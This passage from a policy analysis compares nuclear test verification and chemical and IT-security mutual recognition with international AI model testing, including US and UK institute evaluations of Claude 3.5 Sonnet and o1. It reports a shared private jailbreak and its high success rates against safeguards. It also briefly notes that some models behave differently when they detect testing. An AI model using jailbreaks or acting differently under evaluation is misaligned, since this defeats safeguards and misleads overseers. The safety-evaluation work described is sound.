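2. Each host prepared a bomb with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, drilled the holes and gave the visitors information about the rock.
3. The visitors flew in their own instruments and installed their cables while the hosts watched.
4. The Americans set off the first explosion, called Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. The Soviet Union set off the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured the shock wave each time.
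5. Both countries also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations. They exchanged these records, along with the yields of several earlier tests, so that they could correct the constants in their seismic formulas.

The American government's published estimates of accuracy at the time favoured the method near the explosion:

| | Cable near the explosion | Distant seismometers |
|---|---|---|
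| What it measures | Speed of the shock wave in nearby rock | Size of waves that travel through the earth |
| Claimed uncertainty | A factor of 1.3 | A factor of 2 |
| Likely true yield if the estimate is 150 kilotons | About 115 to 195 | 75 to 300 |
| Access needed | The test hole itself | None |

However, most of the uncertainty in seismic yield estimates came from not knowing the local rock, and a few explosions of known yield could remove much of that uncertainty. Seismologists later used distant recordings of the Semipalatinsk explosion to estimate a yield close to the on-site figures that had appeared in the press. The close-in method was therefore valuable partly because it helped calibrate the seismic method, which required no visitors.

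Both sides worried about what the visitors might learn. A nuclear explosion produces a burst of electromagnetic energy that a nearby cable can pick up, and this signal can reveal how the bomb works. The shape and contents of the canister were also sensitive. The Soviet government, which had long regarded on-site inspection as a cover for spying, was now letting American weapons scientists into a closed military area. The Americans were letting Soviet specialists into the site where they tested their newest weapons.

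The two governments later agreed on rules to limit these risks. Visitors had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could keep the other to take apart, so visitors who hid a spying device in either set risked handing it over. The host could also fit devices that blocked unwanted signals from the cables. These rules let the visitors learn the bomb's yield, which they needed, but as little else about it as possible.

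In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new treaty protocol that drew on the experiment. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none that September, and it came into force in December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used the right there.

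The two countries may not have needed the experiment. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the negotiations of 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring so that nuclear testing could continue. If this is right, part of the dispute was never technical. The experiment still helped, because it is harder for a country to reject a measurement as untrustworthy after its own scientists have made it at the test hole. Van der Vink and Paine also credit the talks with changing attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

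In 1994 Congress added a clause that lets the President share restricted data with another nation to verify a treaty or help control nuclear material. Unlike Britain, the other nation doesn't have to be an ally or to have made progress in building bombs, but the President must still find that the exchange serves both countries' security without unreasonable risk.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

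Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI. They conclude that research into verification, meaning ways to check what other developers are doing, may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. The precedent supports them in one important respect, because in 1988 both sides tested their measuring instruments on explosions the host had chosen, and neither had to show the other its best weapon. Two rival governments could likewise compare their evaluation methods on a model neither needs to keep secret.

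The arrangement for inspecting equipment could also work for AI testing. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner might hide a backdoor, a secret means of entry, in jointly built infrastructure. Letting the host examine an identical copy of the testing software would reduce that risk, though a flaw is easier to hide in a large program than in a cable and a box of electronics.

The British case applies less well to AI, because the American government owned the weapons it shared, whereas private companies own most frontier models. American law treats data on weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company's model is ordinarily a trade secret, which the company may show to anyone it likes. When the American and British institutes test models together, they depend on developers to supply them, so an agreement between the two governments does not guarantee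 that there will be models to test.

Software is also much easier to steal and use than a bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union valuable information, but Soviet engineers still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon, and they did not test one until 1949. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it as soon as they have enough computers. Soviet visitors to Nevada could not have taken the bomb with them, and the explosion destroyed it anyway. A model survives testing, and its owner may not notice that someone has copied it. The Nevada tests are therefore a fair precedent for sharing results or giving supervised access, but a poor one for handing over weights.

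The argument for choosing capable partners is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Congress could reasonably suppose that Britain, with its own hydrogen bombs, had less to gain from American designs than a beginner would. A country with strong AI developers may gain more than a beginner from a leaked training method, because it has the staff and computers to use it at once. Capability still makes a partner more useful and its results more reliable, but it doesn't clearly reduce the damage if the partner cheats.

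The most fundamental difference between nuclear and AI testing is that there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. American and Soviet scientists disagreed for years about how to estimate a yield, but they agreed on what a yield was, and the treaty set the limit in kilotons. A model's score depends on the questions, the tools it can use and how skilfully the testers prompt it, so two honest teams can get different answers from the same model. Some models also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Governments can count the computing power used to train a model, and some already set thresholds by it, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

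Partners could still agree on something narrower, such as how often a model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks under fixed conditions. They would have to agree quickly, because tasks that challenge the best models this year may be too easy for the next ones. The threshold treaty took sixteen years to come into force, but the meaning of a kiloton didn't change in that time.

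## Chemicals and secure software: accepting another country's safety tests

Since 1981, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Another group of governments does something similar for the security of IT products such as firewalls. Both are examples of mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. Members don't have to be allies or have similar governments to trust each other's results, because they inspect each other's inspectors.

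### How a chemical study crosses a border

A pesticide company spends about EUR 21.5 million to test one new active ingredient, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, and government scientists then need almost two person-years to review the data. If every country required its own tests, companies would pay for the same tests several times and laboratories would use more animals.

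The OECD's system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, starts with shared methods. Each OECD Test Guideline describes one test in enough detail for two laboratories to run it the same way, including which organism to use, how many doses to give and what to count.

A laboratory can still be careless or lie about its work. In the 1970s American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated results that companies had used to get products approved. The scandal helped to produce the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which cover how a laboratory organises and records a study. They require a written plan before the work starts, one named scientist responsible for the study, and quality-assurance staff who take no part in it. The laboratory must also keep its raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

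Each government has a monitoring authority that inspects the laboratories on its territory. Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates the authority on site and reports to a joint working party. With these shared teams, 40 countries need only 40 visits in a decade, rather than the 40 × 39 = 1,560 they would need if each country had to check all the others.

Suppose that an Indian manufacturer wants to sell a new industrial chemical in Canada and has to find out whether it damages DNA. The study would go roughly as follows:

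1. The manufacturer hires an Indian laboratory, where the responsible scientist signs a study plan.
2. The laboratory follows Test Guideline 471. It exposes bacteria that cannot make the nutrient histidine to at least five doses of the chemical. Bacteria that mutate back can grow without added histidine and form visible colonies, so an unusually high number of colonies suggests that the chemical causes mutations.
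3. Quality-assurance staff compare the report with the records, and the laboratory archives both.
4. India's monitoring authority, which foreign inspectors have evaluated, confirms that the laboratory complies with Good Laboratory Practice.
5. The manufacturer sends the report to the Canadian government, whose officials must accept the data. If they have good reason to doubt the laboratory, they can ask the Indian authority about it.

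The Canadian officials do not have to accept anyone else's conclusion about the chemical. The agreement covers data and leaves each country to set its own level of protection, so Canada may restrict a substance that India allows. That probably made the agreement much easier to sign.

### How India, Brazil and South Africa got in

In 1997 the OECD's members opened the system to other countries. A newcomer first joins provisionally. It accepts data from the others while it builds its own monitoring authority, but they don't yet have to accept its data. After a visiting team evaluates the authority and the members are satisfied, the country can become a full adherent, with the same rights and duties within the system as an OECD member. South Africa reached this stage in 2003, and India and Brazil in 2011. Argentina, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are also full adherents.

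None of these countries had to join the OECD first. India could read the laboratory rules before it applied, whereas nineteenth-century Japan had to satisfy foreign governments that could keep changing their minds about what counted as civilised. Existing members still judged the applicants, but they also had a reason to accept them, because the OECD worries that its share of world chemical production is falling and that new producers will write conflicting rules. It names China, which is not an adherent, as one of the growing producers.

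The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than EUR 309 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross savings come from pesticide tests that companies do not have to repeat. The programme costs about EUR 8 million a year to run. It also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

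The estimate depends on a guess about what would happen without the programme. Based on surveys of companies that benefit from the programme, the OECD assumed that a second country would otherwise reject 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals. The total includes savings from shared paperwork as well as from accepted data. However, it leaves out pharmaceuticals and the cost of delays, which industry sources think could be as large as the cost of repeated tests. The exact figure is unreliable, but even if the gross savings were a tenth of the estimate, they would be nearly four times the cost.

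### How a security certificate crosses a border

A firewall is harder to test than a chemical, because evaluators first need to know what attacks it is supposed to withstand. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, the maker states this in a document called a security target. Governments and companies can also write a "protection profile", a set of requirements for a whole type of product. The standard's seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. Level 1 involves basic testing, and level 7 includes mathematical proofs about the design. A level 4 product has had more scrutiny than a level 2 product, but it isn't necessarily more secure.

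The governments that accept one another's certificates belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), first ratified in 1999. In September 2026, Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* listed 18 "authorizing" and 18 "consuming" members. An authorizing member has a certification body that supervises laboratories and issues certificates that the other members recognise. A consuming member recognises certificates but issues none under the arrangement. Cyprus joined as a consuming member in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Admitting a consuming member is an easy decision for the others because they never have to rely on its testing.

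A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members watch its certification body handle real evaluations, a procedure called shadow certification. The members' management committee then decides whether to accept it. Experts from other members also reassess established bodies, normally about every five years.

Countries have taken on and given up roles in Common Criteria, and these changes had much more to do with staff and demand than with alliances. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that Qatar and Poland joined as consuming members in 2016 and 2018 and began issuing certificates in 2023. Singapore left in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly, returned a year later as a consuming member and became an issuer in 2019. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cybersecurity agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming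 less relevant to security as a whole, and few British companies wanted the certificates.

The arrangement includes states that would be unlikely allies. Cyprus has agreed to accept certificates issued by Turkey, although the Turkish government does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. India issues certificates, and Pakistan, represented by its Ministry of Defence, is a consuming member, which means it accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. However, the arrangement isn't legally binding, and members may refuse a certificate on national security grounds, so Pakistan's armed forces don't have to rely on an Indian certificate for their secret networks.

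### Why the members narrowed recognition in 2014

Under the original arrangement, members recognised certificates up to level 4 even when makers had written their own security targets. Two firewalls could both have level 4 certificates even though evaluators had tested them against different threats, which made the results hard to compare. On 8 September 2014, the 26 governments then in the arrangement ratified a revision meant to produce "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" evaluations.

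They agreed to recognise checks above level 2 only if the product met a collaborative protection profile. Technical communities write these profiles and the tests that laboratories should run for each type of product. In 2014 each community had about 10 countries and 10 to 20 companies. The new limits applied in full after a three-year transition.

| What the evaluators certified | Recognised before the revision | Recognised after the transition |
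|---|---|---|
| Product that meets a collaborative profile | Such profiles did not yet exist | In full, with checks up to level 4 |
| Maker's own claims, levels 1 and 2 | In full | In full |
| Maker's own claims, levels 3 and 4 | In full | Only as far as level 2 |
| Maker's own claims, levels 5 to 7 | Only as far as level 4 | Only as far as level 2 |

The members continued to accept most of each other's evaluations where they had agreed in detail on what to test, and accepted less where more depended on the individual evaluator. They still allowed deeper evaluations, but foreign governments no longer had to accept the extra testing without checking it themselves.

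Suppose that a German company wants to sell a firewall to a Japanese ministry:

1. The company writes a security target that follows the collaborative profile for firewalls and hires a laboratory approved by the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.
2. The laboratory studies the product and its documentation, runs the tests for that profile and looks for weaknesses an attacker could use.
3. The BSI reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, with a label that shows how far the arrangement covers it.
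4. The company gives the certificate to the ministry, which can accept it without ordering a second evaluation.

If the company had instead obtained a level 5 certificate for its own claims, the ministry would have to recognise it only up to level 2. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that results above the limit count only up to it. The certificate also applies to a particular version of the firewall, so a major update may require more work. In 2017 the members decided to archive certificates after five years unless the maker extends them.

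### What the company does

In both examples, the company chooses the laboratory, pays it and submits the result. Companies also help write the tests, but only governments are parties to the agreements. If Canada refuses the Indian study, the manufacturer can complain to the OECD's secretariat, which encourages such complaints, but Canada's obligation is to the other governments. The firewall maker likewise has no rights under the security arrangement.

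The governments don't have to trust the company much. They can assume that it wants a good result and might choose a lenient laboratory, so they inspect the laboratories and also check the inspectors. They also have leverage, because a company cannot legally sell its pesticide if it refuses to supply the required data. By contrast, an AI developer in most countries can release a model without asking any government to test it.

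### China uses the standard but stays outside

China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336. *Update on the IT Security Standards in China*, by the testing-laboratory company atsec, describes it as identical to the international standard. China updated it in 2024, and the part on assurance, *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024), took effect that November. But China does not belong to the recognition arrangement, so China and the arrangement's members have no commitment to accept each other's certificates. The members cannot tell from the shared standard how well a Chinese certification body applies it.

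Foreign companies may also face separate Chinese reviews. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* that officials can use standards to press companies into reviews that may require source code, the human-readable text of a program. In 2008 China announced new rules for testing security products. After American complaints, it postponed them to 2010 and limited them to government purchases. Industry researchers said at the time that some countries barred banks and other customers from buying security products if the maker had shown sensitive encryption details to Chinese regulators. A company that disclosed those details to pass a Chinese review could therefore lose customers elsewhere.

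Mutual recognition reduces this danger because evaluators in one country can examine the sensitive material, and other governments need to see only the result. For AI, this could matter more than the money saved. UK AISI expected a light round of tests to take only a week or two, so repeating one costs far less than repeating a pesticide study. But each additional tester is another place from which an unreleased model could leak. If Japan accepted a British institute's results, one fewer tester would have access to the model. In the earlier formula, l would fall, while b would stay about the same as long as the British tests were good.

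### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system similar to the OECD's evaluation of monitoring authorities. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it did so to an agreed minimum standard. The proposal focuses on frontier models but could apply more broadly. It excludes systems that states build for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes.

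The proposal borrows from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses their controls on money laundering. It would help protect secrets, because American regulators could inspect American developers without giving an international organisation the details of their models. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure countries with leading developers, but warn that some states may try to use the monitoring organisation to obtain technology.

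Countries would have a much stronger reason to join than they have in the chemicals system. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation could eventually require every certified country to put these bans into its own law. Governments often leave sanctions to others, but here they could avoid imposing them only by acting together.

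However, this only works if the participating countries have markets or chips that outsiders cannot do without. A group that included neither the United States nor China would struggle to put pressure on either. Customs officials would also find it hard to tell whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a car or write the car's software, since the finished car may show no sign of it.

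There is also a risk that a few powerful countries would set the conditions and judge everyone else, as happened with Japan. Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers to sit on the organisation's board alongside those with them, and they propose help with monitoring for governments that cannot afford it. This would be fairer, but a country that failed the assessment would still face a trade ban, whereas a country that fails an OECD evaluation mainly loses the guarantee that others will accept its data. With so much at stake, assessors would come under political pressure to pass friendly countries and fail rivals.

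### Accepting different rules

Another approach, called functional equivalence, requires less uniformity. Countries would keep their different rules and accept one another's if they achieved the same result. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues for this approach in AI governance generally, though not for safety testing in particular. The article draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and reports that very different organisations have arrived at similar priorities.

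International bodies approach transparency, for example, in different ways. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises that human officials should keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, tells people when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions, so governments can cooperate without first agreeing on one set of rules.

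It isn't clear that they do. Telling someone that an AI system helped reject their loan application does not by itself give them a way to appeal. The documents are evidence of what organisations want, not of what their members enforce. Two countries can both promise accountability even if only one has a staffed regulator.

Trade law has a stricter version of this idea. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, an importing country must accept an exporting country's different measures if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they reach the importing country's chosen level of protection. It might show, for example, that its way of treating meat leaves dangerous bacteria at levels no higher than the importing country's method does. The two countries need to agree on how to measure the result.

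Functional equivalence is harder to apply to AI testing than the OECD's approach. Under the OECD's chemicals system, countries agree on how to run a test but may disagree about what to do with the result. If countries use different tests, they also have to know whether both would catch the same dangers. For example, if a British and a Japanese test of a model's hacking skills use different tasks, somebody has to show that a model that passes one would also pass the other, even if the tests look equally serious.

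### The problem of unsettled tests

The most obvious objection to copying any of these systems is that AI evaluation has few settled, repeatable tests. Trager and colleagues largely accept this. They make their scheme conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards, and they recommend developing consensus on model evaluations. The international network of institutes has found in its joint exercises that small differences in setup can change a result.

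Part of the variation is ordinary chance. If a model completes 20 of 50 hacking tasks, its measured success rate is 40%. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 26% to 54%. More tasks would narrow the range. Partners can also fix the model version, the instructions, the tools and the time allowed, much as a Test Guideline fixes the bacteria and the doses.

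A repeatable test can still be wrong. If testers in London and Tokyo use the same poor prompts, they will agree on a reassuringly low score for a model that a skilled attacker could make dangerous. The bacterial test for chemicals also misses some substances that cause cancer and flags some that don't, but scientists can estimate how often it errs by comparing its results with decades of animal studies. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI test results predicted serious harm.

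Chemical safety results also stay valid for longer. Tests that use histidine-deficient bacteria are as useful today as they were in the 1980s, and a compound does not change between the laboratory and the market. But AI developers update their models and the safeguards around them, sometimes without changing the product's name. Software evaluators already face this problem, and a five-year certificate would make little sense for a frontier model that its developer may replace within months.

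The objection therefore rules out automatically accepting another country's verdict that a model is safe. It also weakens the case for certifying jurisdictions, because a regulator can follow every procedure and still approve a dangerous model if the tests are poor. An organisation could reasonably certify that a government has competent staff, secure computers and the power to demand tests. Treating that certificate as evidence about the safety of the models, or basing a trade ban on it, would be much riskier.

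The objection is weaker against sharing narrower results. After 2014, the Common Criteria members reserved fuller recognition for products with detailed common requirements and gave other products more limited recognition, even though they could not yet compare every kind of evaluation. AI institutes could start the same way, by accepting each other's scores on a few fixed tasks and running their own tests for everything else.

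They could agree on record-keeping even sooner, because Good Laboratory Practice does not require a perfect test. An institute could write down its plan before it starts, name the person responsible, record the exact model and safeguards, and keep every transcript. Staff who had no part in the evaluation could check the report, and inspectors from partner countries could visit to see whether the institute follows its own rules. Inspectors would need controlled access to transcripts containing dangerous details. A partner receiving the report would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough, as Canadian officials judge the colony counts for themselves, but it could do so without asking for the model.

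## The American and British institutes test models together, 2024 to May 2026

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test AI models together, five months after each announced an AI safety institute. By the end of the year the two institutes had tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No treaty or law gave them the right to see either model. Their arrangement was looser than mutual recognition, because each institute ran its own tests and neither had to accept the other's results.

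### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures;
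- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- work together on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

The two governments also planned to form similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing.

The summary uses the verb "intend" throughout, so the two countries promised very little. It includes no deadline, no penalty for failing to cooperate, and no promise to show the other country an unreleased model, accept its findings or act on a worrying result. By contrast, Congress wrote detailed conditions into law before the two countries exchanged nuclear weapon designs in 1958.

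The reference to contracts means that if a developer lets one institute test a model on condition that the institute keeps the results to itself, the memorandum does not override that condition.

Donelan publicly justified the partnership mainly by the alliance between the two countries. She called the agreement a "landmark moment" in their long relationship, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). She also told Parliament that the institutes would follow through on commitments from the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Raimondo emphasised usefulness, claiming that the partnership would speed up both institutes' work on risks to national security and society, as quoted in *US, UK Pledge AI Safety Collaboration in a Newly-Signed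 Memorandum of Understanding*, an article on the website Hackster.

Few other governments had a body comparable to Britain's AI Security Institute in the spring of 2024, which helps explain the American choice. Neither the alliance nor the wish to work faster explains it alone, because the United States has dozens of allies and any competent institute could have sped up its work. The British institute reported that May that it had more than 30 technical researchers. It also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work closely with the American institute.

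### Why the developers had to agree

The memorandum mentioned only publicly accessible models. The governments could promise little more, because private companies owned the unreleased models and neither institute had the legal power to demand them.

On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, set out the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it would suggest safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner, so the companies knew from the start that a second government would be involved.

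Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. One of the fullest published examples is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. It offers UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, joint research, and more sharing of technical information. But it is not legally binding, and it does not specify which models the institute will see or how long it will have to test them. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the party to the agreement is Google LLC of California.

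Besides testing, that document covers a possible version of Google's Gemini model for government departments, another based on England's school curriculum, and support for automated laboratories. Under its terms, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. That rules out an explicit trade of access for contracts, but a company that hopes to work with a government in several areas still has a reason to stay on good terms with that government's testers.

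### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released its upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. The developers had received initial findings before release.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, followed the same procedure for much of their work on Sonnet. Staff tried their tests on practice tasks, looked for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software before the full run. In many tests the model worked as an agent, proposing one command at a time until it succeeded or ran out of steps. These methods required access to the model's outputs but not its weights.

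The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They did not test o1's safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with o1's hacking tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

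The main scores come from that summary and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. "Best other" is the highest score among the models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Institute | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | British | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
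| Improving machine-learning models | American | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An "apprentice" is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The machine-learning score runs from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best improvement humans had achieved.

The American institute published its biology results, but UK AISI withheld its own in both exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two institutes agreed on what may be the most dangerous subject they tested. The American institute gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. With access to bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about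 DNA and protein sequences, a result that a partner testing the model only without tools would have missed.

The safeguard tests involved the most sensitive exchange that the institutes have described. UK AISI had developed a private jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, for the previous version of Sonnet. It shared the jailbreak with the American institute, and both tried it on the new version:

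- UK AISI found that Sonnet complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public collection on the first attempt, and with 97.8% within five attempts.
- The American institute tested four jailbreaks, including the British one, on requests from the same collection. With each of them, at least half of Sonnet's answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% scored 1.

The institutes used different grading methods, so their agreement is more persuasive than if one had copied the other's procedure. Sharing the jailbreak also required some trust, because anyone who obtained it could have used it against a model already on sale.

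Anthropic released Sonnet even though the institutes had found that jailbreaks could routinely defeat the safeguards they tested. The institutes noted that other public models had the same weakness, and they had no power to delay the release. Anthropic acknowledged the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI did the same in o1's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, but left out the results.

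### What the scores can support

The two institutes reached opposite rankings on o1's hacking skills. In the American tests, o1 led the best comparison models by ten points, while in the British tests it trailed by ten. A likely reason is that the institutes used different tasks. The American institute used 40 challenges from public competitions. o1 solved four more than the best comparison models, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved. The British institute used 15 public tasks and 32 private ones, which it rated by the skill they required.

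Both gaps could also be due to chance. UK AISI's comparison at apprentice level used 13 tasks, so a single task was worth nearly eight percentage points. For a score of 46% on 13 tasks, one standard error is roughly

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 13) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points, which is more than the difference between the models. There is also a discrepancy in the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Its summary gives o1 46% on these tasks, but its detailed results and NIST's page give 36%.

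Scores from the two exercises are even harder to compare. Sonnet averaged 57% on the American machine-learning tasks in November. In December NIST listed it among the comparison models but gave 49% as the best score in that group. Presumably the institute had changed the test or did not run Sonnet on it again. Sonnet's score on the British apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%. A third government that received only the headline figures could easily have concluded that the models had changed.

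The institutes warned that the results were preliminary and partial, and did not show whether either model was safe to release. They had limited time, and users would probably find better techniques later. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to add software to help it recover from errors. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. UK AISI concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

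The partnership was still worth having. An institute testing o1 alone would have had no warning that another reasonable set of hacking tasks could reverse the model's ranking, and a partner using the same tasks would have been less useful for showing this.

### New names and narrower mandates

Both institutes were renamed under new governments. Donelan's party lost power in July 2024, and President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. UK AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on the online version of its Sonnet results (UK AISI, 2024). The British government wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and to stop prioritising bias and freedom of speech.

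The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems. He also wanted it to protect American companies from what he considered burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

The first of these changes probably brought the two institutes closer together, since both now concentrated on threats that their security agencies also studied. This shift began before the institutes were renamed, as American security agencies had already helped with o1. But Lutnick's instruction about foreign regulation made the relationship more awkward, because CAISI was now supposed to work closely with a foreign government's institute while resisting foreign rules that might result from such work.

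The two governments nevertheless continued the partnership under the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement they signed in September 2025. Later that month, NIST (2025) said the institutes aimed to promote "secure AI innovation", develop best practices for measurement and standards, and understand the most advanced models. The 2024 programme had covered AI safety more broadly.

Joint work with the developers also went beyond the short tests of 2024. In September 2025 NIST reported that CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, had identified security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that the companies had made specific improvements as a result. Both companies described the work as voluntary; OpenAI did so in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

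The institutes had also gained deeper access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that the companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points instead of guessing at them from the model's refusals. The same details would help an attacker, so the companies were taking a larger risk than when they only let the institutes send prompts.

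NIST reported that the two institutes also tested a public model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with Singapore in October and November 2024. This exercise was closer to what was promised in the memorandum than the better-known tests of Sonnet and o1, and it is part of the wider network's history.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do other research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. Staff from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

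CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect its new instructions. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST had promised in 2024 to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies, but did not mention Britain in the 2026 announcement. The announcement therefore gave UK AISI no claim to see what CAISI saw, though the omission doesn't show that cooperation had stopped.

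Microsoft was the only one of the three to announce new terms with both institutes at the same time. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* divides the work between them. CAISI and NIST would help Microsoft develop more systematic ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and misuse. UK AISI would study high-risk abilities, safeguards and the effects of conversational AI on people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* confirms the British part.

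Google DeepMind already had the agreement with the British government described above. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, two of its staff, Isaac and Larter (2025), presented the agreement as an expansion of existing work.

There is no good evidence that xAI had agreed terms with UK AISI by May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that all three companies agreed to tests by both institutes, but the announcements from NIST, Microsoft and UK AISI support this only for Microsoft. ITPro may have applied Microsoft's statement to the other two companies.

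### Alliance, skill or consent?

The institutes needed developers' consent to test unreleased models. Each institute has to obtain it separately, so a company's permission for CAISI to examine a model does not extend to UK AISI.

Companies also have to decide which governments to admit, and the governments' skill appears to have been an important reason for their consent. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that governments bring deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. UK AISI's private tasks and jailbreaks offered a developer something it could not get from public tests. In the formula for deciding when to share, skill raises b, the gain from cooperation.

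The institutes' past conduct probably helped too. Anthropic first consulted with them and later gave them access to its models at various stages of development. It is unlikely to have expanded their role if it had expected them to leak. This is only modest evidence that the institutes were trustworthy, though, because the companies also wanted good relations with both governments.

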